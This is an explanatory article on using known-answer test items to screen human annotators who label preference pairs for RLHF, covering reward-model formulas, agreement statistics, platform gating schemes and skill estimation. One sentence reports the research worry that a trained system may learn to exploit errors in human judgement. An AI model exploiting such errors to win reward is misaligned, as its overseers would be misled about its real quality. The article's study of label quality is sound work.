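# Testing annotators with known-answer items: gated access to labelling work and its effect on preference data

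## What preference labels are and how annotators came to be tested

A preference label records which of two things a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, collect such labels in bulk. They show a person a request and two replies, and the person picks the better one. The developers use these labels to train a second program to score replies, then train the language model to write replies that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

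Annotators are the people a project pays or recruits to label data. Many of them work remotely for small sums per item, and the project knows little about them. One remedy is to test them on known-answer items (also called gold or golden questions), which are tasks whose accepted answer the project fixed in advance. The project's collection of these items is its validation set. The project can use it to turn away annotators who score badly, give harder work to those who score well, and keep checking everyone with items that look like ordinary work. Companies that rated search results tested annotators this way years before anyone needed preference labels for chat assistants, and much of the published experience comes from that older work.

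### From a prompt to a reward model

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the language model produces two responses. Response A is three paragraphs on how air scatters blue light more than red. Response B is one friendly sentence with the wrong explanation that the sky reflects the sea. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair. An annotator reads both responses and marks A as better. Unless the project collects more, it stores only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Nobody can tell from the stored label whether the annotator knew some physics, liked long answers or clicked on the response shown on the left.

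Collecting comparisons addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is hard to write a reward formula for a goal such as helping out in a household, and a program that optimises a faulty formula can collect high rewards while missing the goal. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative feedback instead, such as people's choices between two behaviours.

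A reward model turns the stored choices into a reward. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number. The usual way to train it rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

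Training shifts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, with larger shifts for choices to which the model gave a low probability. In the example, a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 (that is, 1 − 0.73), while a mistaken label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. One wrong label on this pair, which the reward model already ranks correctly, therefore shifts the scores nearly three times as much as one right label. Correct labels on other pairs can outweigh the error, but it still affects the scores later used to train the language model. Among the disputed points about RLHF, Kaufmann and colleagues list the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

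### How to read an agreement rate

Most preference pairs have no known correct answer, so projects often judge label quality by how often people agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people, or a person and a reference answer, choose the same response. A rate of 75% on a two-way choice is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree on half of all items.

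Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two annotators would agree if they kept their habits, such as how often they mark the first response, but ignored the content. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. The table gives two invented sets of 100 preference pairs, each labelled by the same two annotators.

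| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the first response | 40 | 70 |
| Both mark the second response | 35 | 5 |
| Only annotator 1 marks the first | 10 | 10 |
| Only annotator 2 marks the first | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 71% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In the balanced set, annotator 1 marks the first response 50 times and annotator 2 marks it 55 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. In the lopsided set, they mark the first response 80 and 85 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.71. They still disagree 25 times, but kappa drops to 0.14. The marks may be lopsided because the better response happened to come first most of the time, or because both annotators favour whichever response they read first. One cannot tell which from kappa alone, but a project that shuffles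 the order of the responses can rule out the first explanation.

Even the balanced figure doesn't show how often annotators are wrong. Two annotators who both know the answer on half the pairs and guess on the rest will agree about 75% of the time. So will two annotators who know the subject well but make independent slips on 15% of all pairs. The guessers, however, are each wrong on 25% of the pairs, compared with 15% for the others. Both calculations assume that every pair has a right answer.

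### Why a label can be "wrong"

The label error rate is the share of labels that differ from the answer the project is meant to collect. An annotator might mark B, the response about the sea, because she was careless and read neither response, or because she read both carefully but lacked the skill to see that the sky doesn't reflect the sea. The label counts as an error in both cases.

If both answers are instead correct, but A takes three paragraphs and B takes one sentence, an annotator who marks B has made no mistake. Her preference for the short answer is an honest difference of opinion, and her label is an error only by a standard that somebody chose. If the project wanted thoroughness, it should have said so in its instructions.

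Research on crowdsourcing, the practice of giving small tasks to many people online, has paid more attention to careless and unskilled annotators than to those who disagree. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes work by Kazai and colleagues that sorted annotators into five types: spammer, sloppy, incompetent, competent and diligent. The types correlated with accuracy. None of them describes a careful, able annotator with a different opinion, an omission that matters for preference pairs but hardly matters for tasks with an objective answer.

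The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish real disagreement from mistakes. If 75 of 100 annotators mark A and 25 mark B, training on that pair drives the score gap towards 1.1, the value at which the formula gives 0.75. This happens whether the 25 honestly prefer B or would prefer A on reflection but clicked the wrong box.

A test score also doesn't show why an annotator missed items. Three annotators might each get 14 of 20 known-answer items right, where one rushed through the last page, another missed every item that involved arithmetic, and the third chose the shorter response wherever the reference answer was the longer one. All three score 70%, so a gate (a rule that grants or withdraws access to tasks according to a test score) treats them alike. Sensible managers would drop the annotator who rushed, and train the one who struggled with arithmetic or give her other work. They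 would have to consider whether they have any good reason to exclude the one who prefers short answers.

Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method that identifies careless annotators by how long they take. A self-consistency check, which means giving an annotator the same item twice and comparing the answers, will catch random clicking. It cannot catch a firm misconception or distinguish one from a firm preference, because either would lead the annotator to repeat the same answer.

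### The CrowdFlower scheme

The company CrowdFlower passed small tasks from its customers to annotators around the world. In 2010, *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, by Le, Edmonds and colleagues (three from CrowdFlower and one from eBay), described an initial training period followed by known-answer items scattered through the work. CrowdFlower later became Figure Eight and then Appen, whose help pages still describe much the same system. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, a 2013 Microsoft report by Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, described known-answer tasks as common in industrial crowdsourcing.

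For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) paid annotators to compare two machine-written rules, such as two statements about which mushrooms are poisonous, and mark the more plausible one. The task was similar in form to labelling preference pairs, though its purpose was to study how people judge explanations.

Annotators first read the instructions and an example, then took an entry test, which CrowdFlower called quiz mode, made up entirely of known-answer items. Afterwards they could see the accepted answers, with explanations, and contest any that looked mistaken. Those who got at least 70% right went on to the paid work, at seven US cents per judgement. During that work, the platform mixed in more known-answer items, called hidden checks, among the real ones. Annotators who failed too many of these checks lost access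 to the job.

CrowdFlower also used the results to sort annotators into three levels by their average accuracy on earlier jobs. Higher levels gave access to additional and possibly better-paid tasks. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked for Level 2, which the platform reserved for people who had completed over a hundred test questions with very high accuracy. They also removed anyone who finished a page in under 180 seconds. After all the checks, 2,958 judgements from 390 people remained.

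Plausibility is a matter of opinion, so their known-answer items had to be ones where opinion should make no difference. They made these items by shuffling the order of the conditions within a rule. The two versions meant the same thing, so an attentive reader should prefer neither. Somebody who fails such an item has probably not read it or not understood the instructions.

Customers could run the scheme more loosely. Potoniec, Jakubowski and Ławrynowicz (2017), in *Swift Linked Data Miner*, asked annotators whether simple machine-written sentences were true. They skipped the entry test, relied on one hidden check per page, and accepted annotators of the lowest level to get results faster. They removed annotators whose accuracy fell below 70%. Twenty annotators answered each question. When asked whether every written work is a book, ten said yes, nine said no and one said "I don't know".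 All twenty had met the 70% requirement, so a gate of this kind does not remove all disagreement.

Annotators may also give wrong answers because the test items are faulty. In *SemStyle*, Mathews, Xie and He (2018) set the same 70% requirement while collecting ratings of image captions. They found that annotators consistently got a few known-answer items wrong, and they revised or removed those items.

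All three projects use a 70% threshold, but its strictness depends on how often guessing succeeds. On evenly balanced two-way items, guessing earns 50% on average, so a score of 70% is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, by the same arithmetic as kappa. On a caption rating with four options, guessing earns 25%, so the same score is 60% of the way. A project that applies the caption project's threshold to preference pairs is therefore using a weaker filter.

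On Appen's platform, an annotator who fails the entry test gets no pay and can never work on that job, according to the help page *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. The same pass mark (the score that a gate requires) applies to the entry test and the work that follows, according to *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control*. If an annotator's accuracy falls below it at any point, the platform discards all of that person's answers on the job, and *Quality Management* adds that other annotators then supply replacements. Annotators see each known-answer item only once and must stop when the items run out, so *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 of them. With 50 items, a ten-item entry test leaves 40 for hidden checks, enough for 40 pages of work at one check per page.

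These sources are weak evidence that testing improves labels. None of the three research projects ran a parallel group of untested annotators, so they document how the scheme worked but don't measure its benefit. They also didn't collect preference labels for a language model.

### Where a project can use known answers

The most visible use of known-answer items is at entry, before annotators do any real work. Hettiachchi and colleagues advise that an entry test cover the different kinds of question in the task and be hard enough that nobody passes without understanding the instructions. Amazon Mechanical Turk, another large platform for small online tasks, supports such tests.

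The same items can serve as training if annotators see the accepted answer and the reason for it. A project may keep people on practice items until they reach a set accuracy. According to the survey, this is effective for tasks with complicated tools, but the choice of examples may bias the labels. That risk is hard to avoid with preference pairs, because annotators who study the project's answers learn its taste as well as its rules.

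Hidden checks test annotators during the work itself and can catch those who become careless after being admitted. Toloka, a platform launched by the Russian company Yandex, lets customers keep a running skill score for each annotator and block anyone who drops below a threshold. The checks work only while annotators cannot recognise them, and according to the survey, annotators who share information may be able to identify the checks when a large batch contains only a few.

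Filtering happens after collection, when the project checks each annotator's record on the known-answer items and deletes the labels of those who did poorly. The project can try several pass marks on the same data before choosing one, which an entry test doesn't allow, but by then it has usually paid for the labels it deletes.

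## Building test items when preferences have no single right answer

Some preference pairs have an answer that almost every careful reader accepts, and others have none. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples, each a pair of summaries compared by 22 people. In a pair about planning a road trip, one summary covers the choice between childhood haunts and new places, and the other adds a question about the best route. Eleven people preferred each summary. In a pair about a relationship with a married man, all 22 preferred the same summary.

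If those 22 people had chosen at random, they would all have agreed about once in two million tries, so a project can safely use the relationship pair as a known-answer item. To use the road-trip pair, it would have to declare one summary correct, and it would then fail half of all careful annotators and half of those who guess.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many answers in RLHF data are not preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot. A project testing annotators therefore has to find or create pairs that do have a right answer.

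### Answers that people supply

The cheapest method is for the researchers to label the items themselves. For *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), the researchers and a student independently rated the sentiment in product comments and used the average as the reference answer. The researchers acknowledge that labelling the items themselves may bias the result. Averaging also hides disagreement, since scores of 0.4 and 1.0 give the same 0.7 as two scores of 0.7.

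Items of this kind can show whether an annotator applies the instructions as the researchers read them, but not whether anyone else reads them that way. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of research that uses language models to label text, found five papers that gave no figure for agreement among the people who produced their reference labels. It also found reference sets as small as 50 posts out of 68,000, which will probably contain no example of a rare category.

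Several experts working independently make a better reference, but this takes more time. For *OSReward* (2026), six graduate students judged recordings of AI agents operating computers. Three students judged each recording and wrote down their reasons, and three experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a recheck of the hard cases. Written reasons would be just as useful for preference pairs. If they show that a dissenting expert overlooked a sentence, the project can keep the pair, but if she had a good reason for her choice, the project should probably drop the pair.

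Ordinary annotators can replace some of that expert time. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labelled TikTok content for hate speech, and an expert then relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. At those rates, the expert would dispute about six answers in a validation set of 50 majority answers, and about two in a set of 50 unanimous ones. Only one expert did the relabelling, and hate speech can be judged against a definition, which many preference pairs lack.

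Keeping only unanimous items also removes the difficult ones. *BenchPreS* (2026), a study of when an AI assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which three annotators agreed. It excluded, for example, cases about an unusual formatting style in formal writing, which some people find readable and others find inappropriate. A test built this way would contain no such cases, although annotators will meet them in their work.

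The majority answer also depends on which annotators vote. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing accepted answers by vote also means taking a position in the separate dispute over whose preferences should count.

Projects differ in how closely they expect annotators to match the experts. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tested candidates on 50 videos of dangerous events such as arson and required over 98% agreement on the category labels. Seven people became annotators. For ratings of conversations with a chatbot, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) excluded only annotators whose agreement with experts on hidden checks fell below 30%. Such a lenient rule makes sense where careful people may dispute the accepted answer. *D2VBench* (2026) required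 a kappa of 0.75 against expert labels on 50 samples, even though it deals with everyday value dilemmas. Reaching that figure shows that a candidate can reproduce the experts' reading of a dilemma, which is useful if the project wants exactly that reading.

### Answers that anyone can check

Test items can avoid arguments about taste by asking about facts. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences between chatbot responses that place the same advertisement in different positions. Its two attention checks used questions whose answers anyone could verify, such as which version shows the advertisement earlier. Annotators redid the records that failed either check. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) asked people to name the emotions they felt when looking at a picture, but sometimes asked instead which objects they could see.

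These questions show that an annotator looked at the material, but not whether she judges it well. She may notice that one advertisement comes first and still have no idea which version readers would find less annoying. The questions are also easy to recognise, because an annotator who has spent an hour naming emotions will notice one about objects.

A better test item is a pair in which the preference depends on a checkable fact. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built such pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* to evaluate reward models for systems that handle both images and text, but their method would work equally well for testing people. They took exam questions with known answers, had a single model answer each one ten times, and paired a response that reached the right answer with one that didn't. Because both responses came from the same model, differences in style revealed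 little about which was correct.

The researchers discarded the 20% of questions on which all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong. The project offered experts $250 an hour to read the reasoning behind the correct answers. They found flawed reasoning in 40% of the remaining cases, and the researchers discarded those as well. About 48 of every 100 questions remained. A project that checked only the final answers would have kept 80, and would have marked down annotators who rejected a response for its flawed reasoning.

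Checking some computer code takes less expert time. For prompts that asked a model to reproduce a picture of an equation or table in the typesetting language LaTeX, Yasunaga and colleagues ran the model's code and compared the resulting picture with the original. They counted the code as wrong if the similarity score was below 0.7.

Pairs like these can test whether an annotator finds a substantive mistake, but not how well she judges tone, tact or length when both responses are correct. For general prompts where correctness didn't determine which response was better, Yasunaga and colleagues returned to consensus. Three annotators compared each pair, and the researchers dropped it if all three disagreed or if most called it a tie.

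They also found that better instructions can reduce disagreement. After pilot rounds, they told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions and to ignore debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. If annotators disagree about candidate test items, a project should check its instructions before discarding the items.

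### Responses damaged on purpose

A project can also insert the mistake deliberately. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson and colleagues, 2011) proposed generating known-answer items automatically by altering items that people had already labelled, after a manual audit to choose the alterations. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), this method yields more known-answer items without raising costs. The paper also points out that a small pool causes trouble because the same items keep returning and annotators flag them.

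To apply the method to preference pairs, the project might copy the three-paragraph response on why the sky is blue and change one sentence to say that air scatters red light more than blue. The original is then better than the copy by any reasonable standard. If an annotator chooses the copy, the project knows exactly what she missed, which it wouldn't know if the accepted answer came from a vote.

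However, a pair of almost identical texts looks odd, and an annotator can find the altered sentence by comparing them, without knowing any physics. The project could instead have a model write two correct responses separately and then insert a mistake into one, but it would have to ensure that the mistake outweighs any other difference between them. With either method, the project can insert only the kinds of mistake it has thought of.

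How obvious the mistake is determines what the item tests. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, included one response with an obvious error in each session as an attention check, which anyone paying attention should reject. An error in the fourth step of a long derivation would instead test whether the annotator can follow the derivation.

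### Letting a reward model choose the items

All these methods need people to write, label or audit items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose instead to have an existing reward model select items from the project's own unlabelled pairs. Their paper is mainly a theory of how to pay annotators so that they make an effort, and from it they derive two criteria for a known-answer item. Its answer should be highly certain, and its format should match that of the ordinary items.

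One of their models of an annotator shows why certainty matters. Suppose she judges a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise guesses. Let p be the probability that a fully committed annotator would choose the more popular response. Her own probability of choosing it is then

θ × p + (1 − θ) × 1/2 = 1/2 + θ × (p − 1/2)

The further p is from 0.5, the more information a single answer gives about an annotator's effort. If p is 0.5, as in the road-trip pair, θ drops out and the answer gives no information about effort. If p is 0.75, someone who always makes the effort gives the expected answer 75% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who never does. If p is 0.99, the figures are 99% and 50%.

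The format matters because an annotator who recognises the test items can work hard on those and guess the rest, so θ on the test no longer equals θ on the work. Format may also affect which items are certain. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs twice, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing between the two. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Only two people judged each item, so chance probably accounts for some of the mismatch. Even so, a project that needs preference pairs would be unwise to take its certain items from a set of ratings.

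The selection procedure is short:

1. The reward model scores both responses in every unlabelled pair.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into P, the predicted probability that people prefer the first response.
3. The project computes the certainty of each pair as |P − 1/2|, the distance of P from one half in either direction.
4. It takes the n pairs with the highest certainty, and the response that the model favours becomes the accepted answer.

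The pair in the earlier example, with a P of 0.73, has a certainty of 0.23. A score gap of 5 gives a P of 0.993 and a certainty of 0.493, so such a pair would rank far higher. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of items, or up to a hundred. The items come from the same pool as the ordinary work, so they resemble the rest without extra effort.

To check that high certainty means a clear answer, the researchers ran a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, on six existing datasets. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two other reward models gave similar results.

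This result is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the recorded labels were not human preferences. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the labels came from the language model GPT-4. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred. Also, if a project drew 50 items evenly from the top tenth at 90% accuracy, the accepted answer would contradict the recorded label on about five of them. Using only the highest-scoring items should reduce that number.

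### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues then tried such items on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine were known-answer items. Annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The task description told all annotators that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

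For 45 of the annotators, the two items were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model gave the better response a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Survey researchers often use such instructions to catch people who aren't reading. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs by comparing the annotators' choices with the dataset's labels.

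| Type of known-answer item | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with the answer stated | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Annotators who failed either kind of item tended to do worse work elsewhere, and the gap between those who passed and those who failed was larger for the realistic items. Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic items are better at identifying good annotators.

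The result is encouraging, but the comparison between the two kinds of item is fragile. Each annotator answered only seven other pairs, so one answer changes a score by 14 percentage points. With realistic items, annotators who passed got about 6.5 of the seven right, and those who failed got about 5.7. With stated answers, the averages were about 6.3 and 5.8. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was 4.1 percentage points larger with realistic items, which is less than a third of one answer per person.

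A rough calculation suggests that chance could easily produce that difference. Suppose every annotator is right on 88% of the seven pairs, and each group of 45 splits evenly into passes and failures, which makes the comparison as precise as possible. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps (the typical size of a chance swing) is then about 5 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The 11-point gap within the realistic group is harder to attribute to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using realistic items than for their being better than the alternative.

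In the version that Liu and colleagues print, one of the items with stated answers asks how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. The added sentence tells the annotator to select the response that gives hurtful advice, while the general instructions tell her to select the safer one. An annotator who compared the responses carefully and chose on their merits would have failed. Some careful annotators in that arm may have ended up in the failing group, which would narrow the gap.

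Two items are also very few for judging one person, since someone guessing has a one in four chance of getting both right. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the labels, so they measured agreement with an existing dataset, not improvement in a model.

### Certain answers and easy questions

For both the seven ordinary test pairs and the work that followed, the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9, so that the recorded answer would be a reliable standard. This was a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it made the test and the work easy, so the result doesn't show how annotators who passed would handle pairs on which the better response is hard to identify.

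Easy items are common elsewhere. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how quickly people answer different kinds of question, identified inattentive annotators with five items chosen for their unambiguous sentiment. Such items suit that purpose, but they become a problem if a project uses them to decide who is skilled enough for difficult work.

Suppose anyone who reads an easy pair judges it correctly. In hard pairs, one response has a subtle flaw that an ordinary annotator notices half the time and an expert notices 90% of the time. Everyone guesses when they haven't read a pair or haven't noticed the flaw.

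| Annotator | Expected score on easy pairs | Expected score on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill, reads half the pairs | 75% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary skill, reads every pair | 100% | 75% |
| Expert, reads every pair | 100% | 95% |

The easy pairs test carelessness better, since the two ordinary annotators differ by 25 points on them and by only 12.5 on the hard pairs. But the easy pairs can't distinguish the careful ordinary annotator from the expert, who differ by 20 points on the hard pairs. The formula from Liu and colleagues can't distinguish them either, because θ represents effort and no term represents skill. The objection is therefore a very good reason not to promote people for doing well on easy items, but it does little to justify giving up those items as hidden checks.

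A definite right answer can be hard to find. For example, a proof with one invalid step is wrong even if few people notice the error. When Yasunaga and colleagues ran the leading models of late 2024 on their pairs, the best chose the correct response only 72% of the time, although most of the pairs had a definite right answer. Pairs that are hard for a model may not be hard for a person, so this result shows only that a pair can be difficult and still have a definite answer. Selection by |P − 1/2| will probably miss such pairs, because a reward model that doesn't detect the flaw is unlikely to give the two responses very different scores.

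Choosing only high-certainty pairs removes those on which the reward model is unsure, but it can leave in pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. If the model overrates long responses, some of its most certain pairs will be ones that the longer response wins because of its length. Annotators who don't share that preference will fail the test, and the labels from those who pass will train the next reward model to overrate long responses too. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) gives some reason to worry. It compared a widely downloaded reward model with the judgements of three people on 150 pairs and found that the model did significantly worse on subjective examples, where several responses could be right.

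Liu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the reward model pre-screens the pairs and experts filter its selection. The experts should choose a response before they see the model's choice, as the hate-speech expert did with the crowd's labels, because otherwise they may simply approve it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a strong language model, preferably not the one under evaluation, proposes reference labels and people verify them by hand. The equivalent precaution for annotator tests is to avoid picking items with a reward model trained on the project's own earlier labels. Experts who only filter the model's selection still can't add the hard items it left out.

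The guide also advises researchers who plan to analyse subgroups to make sure that the reference set represents those subgroups. A project could likewise make sure that its validation set covers different topics and types of mistake. Otherwise, the set could consist entirely of harmful requests if those produced the largest score gaps.

A different kind of reward model might choose test items better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that predict both an average score for a response and the spread around it, trained on datasets in which several people labelled each pair. In principle, a project could use such a model to reject a pair whose average scores are far apart if the predicted spread was also large. The experiments evaluate these models as reward models and don't use them to choose test items.

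Before using a model to select test items, a project can test it on pairs that several people have already labelled. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares how strongly reward models, including the Skywork model that Liu and colleagues used, favour one response when annotators agree and when they disagree. If a model is just as confident on the disputed pairs, its confidence can't be used to identify pairs with a clear answer.

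For harder items, a project has to look beyond the model's favourites. The ten attempts that Yasunaga and colleagues collected for each exam question give a rough measure of difficulty, since a question the model answers correctly nine times is probably easier than one it answers correctly twice. The project can also make damaged responses harder to judge by making the error smaller or placing it deeper in the text. Either way, it should try the items on people first and keep as hard items those that experts get right independently but ordinary careful annotators often miss. It should also score the easy and hard items separately, since a single total wouldn't show which kind a candidate missed.

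## Estimating an annotator's skill from a few answers

Suppose an annotator gets eight of ten known-answer items right. On another ten items she might have got six or all ten. The test is meant to estimate her true accuracy, the share she would get right over a very long run of similar items, but ten answers leave that very uncertain.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, puts a number on the uncertainty. It contains every accuracy p that satisfies

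|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of items. The square root is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, and the factor 1.96 makes such intervals contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

| Score | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 out of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 out of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 out of 100 | 71% to 87% |

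An annotator who answers 8 out of 10 items correctly could be excellent or guessing at random. If the items are so clear that anyone who reads them answers correctly, her accuracy is 1/2 + θ/2, where θ is again the share of pairs she judges properly. The interval for θ then runs from zero to 89%.

A project that has tested many people before can use their results to steady the estimate. Suppose earlier annotators were right 75% of the time on average, and their accuracies followed a beta distribution with parameters 15 and 5 (a humped curve between 0 and 1). The project can then treat a newcomer as if she had already given 20 answers, 15 of them right:

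estimate = (15 + correct answers) / (20 + items answered)

Statisticians call this starting assumption a beta prior. For 8 correct answers out of 10, the estimate is 77%, with a 95% range of about 60% to 90%. A score of 5 out of 5 gives 80%, while 45 out of 50 gives 86%, so the annotator with the longer record gets the higher estimate despite her lower raw score.

The range is narrower because it also draws on other people's results. If the project has tested students and now recruits physicists, the formula will pull the physicists' estimates towards 75% without justification. The pull weakens as answers accumulate. For example, someone who answers 95 out of 100 items correctly gets an estimate of 92%.

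*Cheaper and Better* (2015) shows the benefit of allowing for uncertainty when choosing annotators. In its simulation, 31 annotators with ten known-answer questions each labelled 1,000 two-choice items. A selection method that penalised noisy accuracy estimates always chose fewer than ten annotators, and their combined labels were better than those from a method that spent its whole budget on the top scorers. But the simulated annotators varied widely in accuracy, which was drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 2.3 and 2, making about 44% of them worse than a coin toss. Careful selection should bring a smaller gain among people who have already been through some recruitment.

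### The same score on easy and hard items

The interval and the prior both treat all items alike. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, separates the skill of the person from the difficulty of the item. For a choice between two responses, the two-parameter version with an adjustment for guessing is

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (s − b)))

Here s is the annotator's skill and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with skill. The last fraction has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap between skill and difficulty in place of the gap between two scores. The two halves account for guessing, since without them the formula would give an annotator with very little skill almost no chance of a right answer.

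The table uses a discrimination of 1.5 throughout.

| Annotator | Easy item (b = −2) | Hard item (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (s = 0) | 98% | 59% |
| Expert (s = 2) | 99.9% | 91% |

Someone who scores 80% on a long test of these easy items has an estimated skill of about −1.7, far below the ordinary annotator. The same score on the hard items gives an estimate of about 1.3, well above the ordinary annotator but still below the expert.

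The discrimination parameter a helps identify bad test items. If skilled and unskilled annotators do equally well on an item, a is zero and the item can't measure skill. If skilled annotators do worse, a is negative, most likely because the accepted answer is wrong.

Guessing reduces how much a two-choice item reveals about an annotator's skill. When the item's difficulty matches that skill, the item provides a third as much information, by the usual statistical measure, as it would if nobody could guess the answer. A test made of preference pairs therefore needs about three times as many items for the same precision.

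To estimate a and b, a project needs answers from many people to the same items. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) cites models by Whitehill and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues that jointly estimate annotators' ability and question difficulty. A project can also use these estimates to decide which questions to give each annotator. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018), assigning questions at random, without regard to expertise or difficulty, often costs more than necessary. A small project that can't fit such a model can still sort its items into easy and hard by hand and compare annotators within each group.

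The formula has no term for carelessness. An expert who reads only half the pairs and guesses on the rest will miss about a quarter of even the easiest ones, and a fitted model may give her a very low skill estimate. The pattern of her answers is more informative than the estimate. If she misses easy items about as often as hard ones, project staff should suspect inattention.

### Estimating skill without known answers

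When several annotators label the same pairs, a project can estimate their skill from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. In slides for a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) sets it out in four steps:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those answers to estimate the annotator's error rates.
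3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two annotators are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whichever response is better, and make their mistakes independently. Then

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement rate − 1

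Three annotators give three such equations, one for each pair of people. If the agreement rates are 74%, 58% and 56%, the equations have just two solutions. Either the annotators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. We can't tell from the labels which solution is correct. Dawid and Skene's method normally arrives at the first because it starts from the majority answers.

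Accuracy estimates can change which response is judged better. Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy chooses response A, and two others with 80% and 60% accuracy choose B. Majority voting selects B. But the probability that the first annotator is right and the others are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. If the two responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.048) = 60%.

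The full method estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer, which shows differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. Ipeirotis gives the example of an annotator who rated websites as G (suitable for everyone) or X (adult). The annotator labelled 99.9% of the G sites as G, but also 99.2% of the X sites. If 90% of the sites were G, this person could be right 90% of the time without looking at them. In preference work, a table of error rates would also show when an annotator nearly always marks the first response.

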